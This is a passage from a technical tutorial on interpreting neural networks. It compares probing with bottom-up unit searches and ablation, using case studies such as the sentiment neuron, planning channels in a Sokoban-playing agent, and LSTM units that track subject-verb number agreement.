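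Control tasks can mislead because the state contains the word's identity, which also helps the probe learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a language model for the label. The method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests indicated that this method was the least able to learn a task by itself. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the concept is absent.

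*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how few bits it takes to encode the labels, given the states. This measure includes the effort of learning as well as the final errors, and it avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

A control also has to preserve the information that a probe might use as a shortcut. In a chain of reasoning, for example, a probe might use an activation's position to predict its label. To control for this, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of two transformers, shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls, so position alone could not explain their success. For the arithmetic GRU, a similar control would shuffle the running totals among expressions with the same bracket structure,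 at the same step.

Large states make the problem worse, even for linear probes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from enough random features of the input. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random features were enough for almost perfect recovery. This matters less for a GRU with 15 units than for a 128-by-128 memory matrix.

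Kutluozen and colleagues recommend also predicting the features from the concept, to see how much of their variation it explains. With 1,024 features, the probed quantities explained 99% of the variation in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20% in a random one, although a probe recovered them equally well from both. But a low percentage would not rule out a real representation, because if only one of 650 units tracked quotations, quotation would explain very little of the state's variation.

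### Information the network does not need

Even a selective probe may detect something that plays no part in the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with bidirectional LSTMs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and others on the same amount of ordinary data. Because tense never varied for the first group, it could not help those networks choose an answer. They repeated the comparison with singular subjects and with singular objects.

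The table gives probe accuracy for the version that averages the hidden states over each sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The scores hardly changed when the property was made useless. The probe memorising words does not explain this, because the words that carried the property in its test data did not appear in its training data.

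The probe had mostly been detecting information already in the word vectors, which had been trained on other text before the networks learned their task. In another comparison, starting with random vectors instead reduced the score for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random starting vectors, networks trained on past-tense sentences scored about the same as those trained on ordinary data.

An artificial task gave a clearer result. The networks read two strings of letters and judged whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c", irrelevant to the answer, at random into half of the strings. Probes still identified the strings that contained it with accuracy well above chance. Their accuracy was lower on networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information it doesn't need because nothing forces the network to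 discard it.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. If a suitable probe cannot find a concept, the network probably doesn't use it in an easily readable form. If the probe succeeds, the researcher still has to find out whether the network uses the information. In the pretrained models that Jiang studied, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe read the variable best.

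Bottom-up searches also don't show that the network uses what they find. They start from strong activity, whereas a probe can rely on tiny differences spread over hundreds of units, but strong activity isn't evidence of use. For example, unit 12 in the arithmetic GRU changed sharply with the mode but hardly affected the answer.

### Whether patterns found without labels match probes

Researchers can compare sparse autoencoders directly with ordinary probes by checking how well the autoencoders' atoms predict a labelled concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for two transformers, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the atoms whose average activation differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128, and trained a linear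 probe on those atoms alone. They compared this probe with five types of probe trained on the model's ordinary activations.

Adding the atom-based probes to the available methods did not improve the results on average, even with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. With only the last token of each text, the atom-based probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when they could use each atom's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

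One atom seemed to represent living rooms. It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. But it scored only 0.64 on French translations and was not active on the French phrase itself. Its top English contexts alone would have supported too broad an interpretation.

Probes also outperformed autoencoder atoms in other settings. On *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known patterns, ordinary probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the most common patterns, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict errors in the model's estimated direction with a score of 0.925, but no single atom passed the study's checks for the same quantity.

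The training data matters too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes tests on GPT-2 small, a transformer, using the task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Autoencoders trained on text from the task came close to a dictionary that researchers had built with labels, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers tried more settings for the task-specific autoencoders.

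Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these negative results all concern concepts that someone specified in advance. Sparse autoencoders are at a disadvantage there because their reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations. The paper argues that they are good at producing concepts that nobody had thought to test. In one study, for example, a language model had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the model began the next line, so it seemed to be planning the rhyme.

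Peng and colleagues also point out that an imperfect atom can still lead to a correct discovery. Once the atom has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and test the concept without the atom. This is a good reason to use bottom-up searches to generate hypotheses, provided researchers do the follow-up test, but it doesn't make the initial interpretation of the atom any more reliable.

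All of this evidence about language models comes from transformers. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the memory of a recurrent language model. One could start with Young's atom for delimiters in numbered lists, train a probe on the same memory matrices to detect those delimiters, and compare the two on new text.

A search can also start from a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, then ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The tokens where its output was highest were mostly punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space, so the probe had learned a quirk of the dataset. The researchers had first found this flaw through an atom, but the probe's top contexts revealed it too. The same check would work on a recurrent network, with its stored states ranked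 by $w \cdot h_t$.

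## The same network studied from both directions

Researchers have rarely applied both approaches to the same recurrent network. The two most complete examples are a language model trained on product reviews and an agent that plays a puzzle game. In both cases, researchers probed the network first and inspected single units later.

### A unit that tracks the tone of a review

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon reviews. It was a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. They then trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using the value of $\tanh(c)$ for each unit after the last character. The probe had an L1 penalty, which means that training minimised

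$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on unit $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every non-zero weight adds to the total, so the probe drops units that contribute little. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, and looking into this led them to one that predicted sentiment almost by itself.

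On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this one unit classified sentiment with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the unit contains almost all the information the network retains about sentiment.

They then coloured the text of some reviews by the unit's value, as Karpathy and colleagues had done. The colouring showed when the value changed, which the probe could not show because it received only the final state. The value shifted sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and often again at the end of a sentence. In a sentence about something getting "lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the full stop. The six published examples were drawn at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so typical reviews may look less tidy.

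Searching for each unit's top contexts might also have found this unit, but someone would have had to notice it among 4,096 lists. They would also have needed lists from both ends of its range to see that it tracks more than praise.

The researchers also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were mostly favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, although some of the negative samples contained praise, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper gives samples but no count of how often the tone matched the fixed value, so the size of the effect is unclear.

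### What the other units contain

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the same trained network to test how much a probe depends on the sentiment unit. They trained probes on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives percent accuracy on four datasets.

| Dataset | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit only |
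|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Short film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit made almost no difference, so the other units contain enough information about sentiment to replace it. The last column also shows that the original comparison used IMDB, which is the most favourable of the four datasets to the single unit. Using only that unit produces about a tenth more errors than using all the units on IMDB's long reviews, and between a quarter and two fifths more on the three datasets of short texts.

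Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 probes on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them beat the sentiment unit alone. Only about 2% of such sets would include that unit, so it can't explain their success. The comparison is uneven because each probe used 100 units instead of one, but it does rule out sentiment being stored in only one place.

However, they removed the unit only from the probe's input, and the network still ran with it. At each step, every unit's gates can depend on the previous values of all the others, so information could have spread from the sentiment unit to the rest before they applied the probe. Their results show that the final state holds sentiment redundantly, but not whether the network could still track sentiment without this unit. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*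 that a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment in transformers. A direction can combine many units, so a network can represent sentiment along one dimension without a dedicated unit.

In a second experiment, the researchers added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, and the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten words reduced accuracy to about 50%. A probe on the average state over the whole text was hardly affected in most of these tests.

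So the final state seems to reflect the tone of the latest text more than the verdict of the whole review. This was not visible from the labels, because each review had only one and most reviews end in the tone in which they began. The coloured text had already suggested this, and Radford and colleagues describe the unit as an estimate of local sentiment.

### Probing a game-playing agent for its plans

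In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Some of the best agents for this game use a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three LSTM layers whose states are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per layer at each square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, and it works like a single unit copied to every square. The network runs through its layers three times before each move.

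These agents learn by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They solve more levels when given extra time before the first move, which suggests planning but could have other explanations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the cell state. Their two concepts for each square were the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never, and they labeled the squares using the agent's later moves.

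A linear probe given only the 32 cell-state numbers at a square predicted both concepts far better than the same type of probe given the raw picture of the board. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped greatly with the raw picture but very little with the cell state. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the square where the move will happen. Making the agent wait five steps before moving also improved the predictions, as expected if the agent uses the time to refine a plan.

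When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes on the board, the arrows formed connected routes. Some grew forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method, but the evidence consisted of examples that the researchers interpreted by eye.

They tested whether the plans affected the agent's behavior on 200 hand-made levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. To make the agent choose the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

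| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance on the short route can push the agent onto the only alternative. Their results varied widely between sets. But the probe vectors did much better in most cases, so the directions the probes found do influence the agent's moves.

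In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a separately trained DRC agent. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4 out of 100 on hard levels and could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared them, and their probe for a plan's value failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly among alternatives.

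### Reading the same plans from single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, inspected all 96 channels of that network's hidden state by hand and could label 75 of them. They already knew from the earlier probes what to look for. Twenty channels track where a box will move in one direction, ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Another eight represent the next action, and eight mostly mark the targets.

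To check the labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the channels respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some of the difference comes from the number of channels, but doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

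They then edited channels to make the agent choose a different move and compared the results with those of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Agent changed its move as intended (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3 |
| Box probe | 82.5 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 |
| Agent probe | 20.7 |

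Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive but not causal representation, because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This fits the result for the agent's moves but is too strong for the boxes, where the probe came within four points of the channels. Even that gap may not be meaningful, because the earlier paper tested its probes on hard levels, while the later one uses medium-difficulty levels unless it states otherwise.

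Inspection revealed two things the probes had missed. First, the network keeps separate channels for moves within about ten steps and for moves further ahead. If two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. The probe's label was only the next push from each square, so it could not represent a second one.

Many channels are also offset from the board by a square or two, so a plan to push a box from one square may appear in the numbers for its neighbour. A probe that reads and edits only the numbers at the square itself would partly miss such channels, which may be another reason the agent probe had so little effect.

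Because the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could also trace how the network builds it. The weights that process the picture start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Recurrent weights then extend each segment one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This confirms the bidirectional pattern that Bush and colleagues had seen in their drawings, although they studied a different network. When a segment runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few moves, so another route can develop.

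If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers deleted the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold competing plans and choose between them, contrary to the low-confidence conclusion from the probes.

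The probe for value may have failed because the network doesn't use an explicit score to choose a route. Short routes usually win because they are complete sooner. To test this, the researchers set up a 13-move route and a 7-move route, each two squares short of its target, and the network chose the longer one. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong quantity, even when the network does something close to what they had in mind.

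Studying the weights also led to the prediction that strengthening the recurrent weights should help on levels larger than the 10-by-10 boards used in training, because activations fade as a path grows. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve a zigzag level on boards up to 25 by 25. Without this change, it failed on boards larger than 15 by 15.

Much about the network is still unexplained, including what determines when it switches from one box to another. The 21 unlabelled channels may also matter more than the paper suggests. A regression on the positions of objects and the agent's future moves predicted their activations with an average correlation of 0.40, close to the 0.48 for channels that combine several directions.

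To test whether the result held beyond one network, Taufeeque and colleagues automated the labelling. A program scored how well each channel alone predicted future moves and labelled those that scored above 0.95 (guessing would score 0.5). On the original network, these labels agreed only moderately with those made by hand, with an F1 of 0.74 for box and agent channels. In four other networks trained from different seeds, the program found between 28 and 36 planning channels, compared with 38 in the original. The method amounts to probing one channel at a time for concepts already refined through inspection.

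### Networks that imitate a known process

Nobody knows in advance what a network trained on reviews or Sokoban ought to represent. A hidden Markov model provides a cleaner test because the researcher writes it down. It is a random process that moves between a few states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. An observer sees only the symbols. ("True states" here means the states of this process, as opposed to the network's hidden state.)

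In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model. In one family of these models, the true states form a chain. The state at one end almost always emits the first symbol, the state at the other end almost always emits the third, and any states in between emit a mixture. The researchers varied the chain's length from two to five states.

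Without noise, the trained network's activity always settled at a single point, rather than at a separate resting point for each true state. With noise, it circled through regions where it moved slowly, crossing quickly from one to the next. A different symbol was most likely in each slow region. Adding true states to the chain did not add slow regions, because the network produced the intermediate mixtures in another way.

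A bottom-up search would probably group this network's activity by slow region and find two states, even if the process had five. That result would roughly describe the network, though not the process, because the network reproduces the statistics without a separate region for each true state. So knowing how the data arose isn't enough to determine what the network represents.

Inspection also identified six units whose input was strongly negative in the slow regions and turned positive during crossings. Three drove crossings in one direction and three in the other. Silencing them kept the network in its current region, while doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. These units are active only briefly, so top contexts chosen for a steady output could easily miss them.

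Torre and colleagues did not train probes for the true states. This would be difficult in their set-up because the network generates its own sequence, so no true state accompanies each step. A network that reads sequences from a known process is easier to probe. Its best possible summary of the past is a belief, the probability of each true state given the symbols so far. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs, to predict the next symbol of several such processes. A linear map from the trained networks' activations recovered the correct beliefs with much lower error than one fitted to untrained networks.

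For one of these processes, called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map from the LSTM reproduced it. A search could easily have reduced this pattern to a few clusters. But *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a study of transformers, points out that in Mess3 a linear formula converts beliefs into next-symbol probabilities and back, so linear probes cannot show which of the two a network represents. The study therefore compares belief probes with controls based on next-symbol probabilities. Across 40 processes, the probes recovered beliefs better than the controls allowed, by about the margin that theory predicts.

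### Combining search and probing

In these cases, probes measured how well the state predicted a concept, and inspection showed where the concept was too coarse. A researcher who starts without a concept can alternate between the two methods.

Searching from a seed phrase or from one unit's top contexts can suggest a hypothesis about what the hidden states represent. The researcher then turns that hypothesis into a rule for labelling text. If two people can't apply the rule consistently, it is too vague to probe.

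If there are too many units to search, it helps to rank them first. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of networks for translation and other language tasks, ranks units in two ways. One uses a classifier trained on labelled linguistic properties. The other uses no labels and ranks units by how strongly their activity correlates with that of units in separately trained networks.

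To measure a pattern found by the search, researchers can label new text, including plenty where the units are inactive, and train three probes: one on the units from the search, one on the same number of random units, and one on the whole state. Control tasks can show how much each probe could memorise.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Selected units match the whole state and beat random units | The search found most of what a linear probe can use |
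| Whole state does much better than selected units | The search missed some of the relevant units |
| Random units do as well as selected units | The information is widespread, and the selected units are not special |
| All three do badly | The reading is wrong, or a linear probe can't recover the concept |

The sentiment unit would give a mixed result. It does nearly as well as the whole state on long reviews, but 100 random units contain the same kind of information.

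A researcher can collect the probe's most confident mistakes on text it did not see in training, keeping false alarms separate from misses, and use them as seed phrases for a new search or simply read them. When Donnelly and Roegiest compared a probe on the final state with one on the average state, the two shared 30% to 40% of their errors. Some of the shared errors they read expressed sentiment indirectly, such as a review that described a film as several famous writers and directors thrown into a blender. Accuracy figures alone would not have shown this shared weakness.

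A probe's errors can share a property by chance, so the researcher should also check how common that property is among the probe's correct answers. Suppose a search suggests that some units mark quotations, and a probe on those units gives 100 false alarms on new text. Sixty of them fall in short tags, such as "he said", that interrupt a quotation, but such tags make up only 2% of the unquoted text that the probe classifies correctly. The units might instead mark a speech that has not finished yet.

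The revised interpretation predicts that the units will stay on during a tag in the middle of a speech but switch off before a tag at the end. Testing it requires another batch of new text. The cycle of testing and revision can stop when the remaining errors have no more in common with one another than a random sample of correct answers do.

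## Testing a reading by changing the state

Neither a list of matches nor a probe's accuracy shows that the network uses what the researcher found. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read information about sentence structure from small transformers trained to match verbs to subjects, but the models could choose the right verb without it.

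Ablation directly tests whether the network uses a unit. The researcher fixes the unit at some value, lets the network continue, and measures how its output changes. If the unit marks plural subjects and the network relies on it, fixing it should cause wrong verb forms after plural subjects and leave unrelated predictions unchanged. If nothing changes, the network may not use the unit, or other units may serve the same function. The earlier examples of fixing the sentiment unit and replacing writes to a Gated DeltaNet memory were tests of this kind.

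### What to put in place of the activation

The simplest replacement for a unit's value is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Common alternatives are the unit's average value over a set of inputs and its value on a different input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Take two sentences that differ only in the concept, such as the number of the subject. Let $a$ be the unit's activation in the sentence under test, $a'$ its activation in the partner sentence, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Fixing the unit at $v$ then gives a dose of

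$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two sentences, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its value from the partner sentence. The table shows the effect of a dose of 0 on three invented units.

| Activation, plural subject | Activation, singular subject | Dose of zero in the plural sentence | Dose of zero in the singular sentence |
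|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −3 | 3 |

Setting a unit to zero removes its information about number only for the unit that has opposite values after singular and plural subjects. The unit that is already at 0 after singular subjects keeps its value in the singular sentence, but in the plural sentence it now signals a singular subject. For the last unit, zero is a more strongly singular value than the unit had in either sentence.

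An average over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences would give a dose of 0 in every row. But averaging removes only information that varies across the chosen inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every input had a plural subject, the average would still indicate a plural.

The choice of replacement values can greatly change the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a transformer that seemed responsible for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs.

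Replacing values with averages tests whether the model needs them, while swapping in values from another sentence tests whether they are enough to determine the output. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used both methods on 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, a transformer. They measured the gap in log probability between the correct and incorrect verb forms, which was 3.48 in the intact model. Averaging reduced the gap to 0.76, a loss of 78%, so the model needs these components. Swapping in their values from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number moved the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 produced by changing the subject itself. These few components are therefore almost enough to determine the verb form.

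### Two units out of 1,300

The best-known ablation study of an LSTM is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). It studies how an existing language model, with two layers of 650 units and trained on English Wikipedia, makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boys near the car greet", the network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processes the singular noun "car".

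They generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The network was right about a sentence if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. The table gives percent accuracy, with a dash where zeroing the unit lowered it by less than 10%.

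| Example | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

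Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 lowered it only when the subject was singular. Removing any other unit didn't consistently bring accuracy close to chance on the hard sentences, where the second noun differs in number from the subject. This comparison makes the result convincing because it shows that losing a unit doesn't always make the network fail.

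### How the gates protect the number

Lakretz and colleagues then plotted the gates of both units, averaged over all sentences of each type. In "the boys near the car", unit 776 behaves roughly as follows. At "boys", the forget gate closes and clears the cell, while the input gate opens and lets in a negative value. Through "near the car", the input gate stays close to 0 and the forget gate close to 1, so "car" cannot overwrite the stored value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value reaches the prediction. The unit's output weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, so its value favours one form over the other.

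After a singular subject, the input gate of unit 776 stays mostly shut and the cell holds little. The unit therefore resembles the second unit in the table of doses, apart from the sign, which explains why setting unit 776 to zero affects only plural subjects. Unit 988 does the reverse. However, the input gates are still slightly open at the word after the subject, which doesn't quite fit this account. The authors speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

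Both units store number as a negative value, so an LSTMVis search with a positive threshold or a list of the highest activations would miss the steps when they store it. Ablation found the units because it doesn't depend on how a unit encodes anything. But like probing, it requires choosing a concept first, in this case agreement.

To find what opens and closes the gates at the right time, the researchers also trained a regression to predict how deeply each word is nested in the grammatical structure of its sentence, using data in which depth did not simply follow the word's position. A few units had unusually large weights in the regression, and ablating them together hurt performance on most of the hard tasks more than ablating random sets of the same size.

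One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and drops right after it, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to units 776 and 988 are among the strongest those units receive. They push the forget gates open and the input gates shut, as they must be for the two units to keep a grammatical number. This is good evidence for how the mechanism works, but the ablation covered the whole group, so the evidence for unit 1150 itself comes from its activity and its weights.

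### The test sentences decide what ablation finds

The researchers also ran the ablations on sentences from natural text. Ablating unit 776 still reduced accuracy, from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had no large effect, so testing on these sentences alone would have missed half of the mechanism.

The likely reason is that natural text mixes many kinds of sentence. Suppose one sentence in ten has a singular subject followed by a plural noun, and ablation lowers accuracy on those by 33 points. The overall average would then fall by only about 3 points. Reporting each type of sentence separately is therefore better, including the types for which the reading predicts a large effect. Natural text is still useful for checking that a mechanism isn't limited to the templates. Yao and colleagues found their components in one template and tested them on 80 examples from Wikipedia, where the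 two scores were 73% and 82%.

The kinds of error an ablation causes matter as well as their number. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) ablated single units of an LSTM that reads a word's sounds and then repeats them. Most ablations left the error rate below 20%, but removing unit 49 raised it to as much as 80%. The errors were mostly on long words, because the damaged network stopped too early, so the unit seems to have more to do with when to stop than with storing the sounds.

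### When no single unit matters

In the study of agreement, the network still handled short sentences such as "the boy greets" after any single unit was ablated. Lakretz and colleagues found that other units were also carrying the subject's number. They trained a linear classifier to read that number from the network without units 776 and 988, then applied it to later words in the hard sentences. The classifier was accurate for a few words, but around the second noun its answers became almost always wrong, because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

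The researchers identified ten such short-range units. Ablating all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units, of which they tested 1,000. So when ablating a single unit has no effect, this shows only that the network can perform the task without that unit.

*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) gives another example, a recurrent network in which no single ablation did significant harm. Accuracy stayed high after about 20 of the fastest-oscillating units were removed, but removing the slow units first lowered it much more.

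A researcher can't test every group of units, because 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs even before counting larger groups. A bottom-up search can suggest a group to test, such as the units that were on in a seed phrase. The researcher can then compare that group with random groups of the same size and similar activity.

A further option is to remove a direction instead of a set of units. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, the new state is

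$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

In the earlier two-unit example, where A held $(q+p)/2$ and B held $(q-p)/2$, setting A to zero damages both the quotation and parenthesis information. Removing the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $p/2$ in A and $-p/2$ in B, which erases the quotation information and keeps the parenthesis information intact. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing directions in networks that store a feature many times over. In the paper's language model, ablating one easily readable unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats.

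### Repeating the study in other networks

A mechanism found in one trained network could be due to chance in its starting weights. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the work in Italian, with one existing LSTM and 19 that they trained from different random starting weights. In each network they ranked all 1,300 units by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten.

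For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, ablating fewer than four units reduced every network's accuracy to chance, and average accuracy reached chance after two. Ablating more units made the networks choose the singular verb most of the time. The paper attributes this to a default towards the singular. Setting the ablated units to zero may also contribute, because a unit that is active only for plural subjects is already close to zero after a singular one. For grammatical gender, average accuracy was similarly close to chance after three ablations.

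In 19 of the 20 networks, the most damaging units stored number in the same way, with an input gate that opened at the subject and a forget gate that stayed open until the verb. The code varied more. In seven networks, a single unit held opposite values for singular and plural, while the others had units for only one of the two. The claim that a few gated units carry number to the verb therefore holds much more widely than the claim that unit 776 marks plural subjects, which is true of one network. The WriteSAE atoms described earlier were much less consistent between runs.

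Lakretz and colleagues also predicted from this mechanism that if only a few units can hold grammatical number over a distance, the network should make errors when it has to hold two numbers at once. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it has to store the number of both "boy" and "farmer". As expected, the networks handled the outer verb, "knows", but failed on inner verbs like "watches", where accuracy could fall below chance. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder, but stayed above chance.

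Even if several training runs produce the same mechanism, another might also work. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised new networks when their activity resembled that of earlier ones, and the new networks learned the same tasks in different ways. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that, on a different task, ordinary training produced several internal structures, depending on the starting weights.

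A mechanism can also change within one training run. Yao and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, two attention heads carried number early in training and a different head was mainly responsible for it later, although accuracy hardly changed. It seems that no one has tested whether the units that carry number in an LSTM change in this way, so it is safest to say which checkpoint a reading describes.

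### Using other networks to find important units

Comparing networks can also show which units to study, without any labels. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that networks trained separately should learn similar important properties, so a unit with a close match elsewhere is probably important. They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into one of five languages, and three simply reproduced the English. Each unit $i$ in network $m$ received the score

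$$\text{MaxCorr}(i, m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left| \rho\left(x_i^{m},\, x_j^{m'}\right) \right|$$

where $x_i^m$ is the unit's activation over all the words of a text and $\rho$ is the correlation. The score is therefore the strongest correlation with any unit $j$ in any other network $m'$. Taking the absolute value allows for units that encode the same thing with opposite signs.

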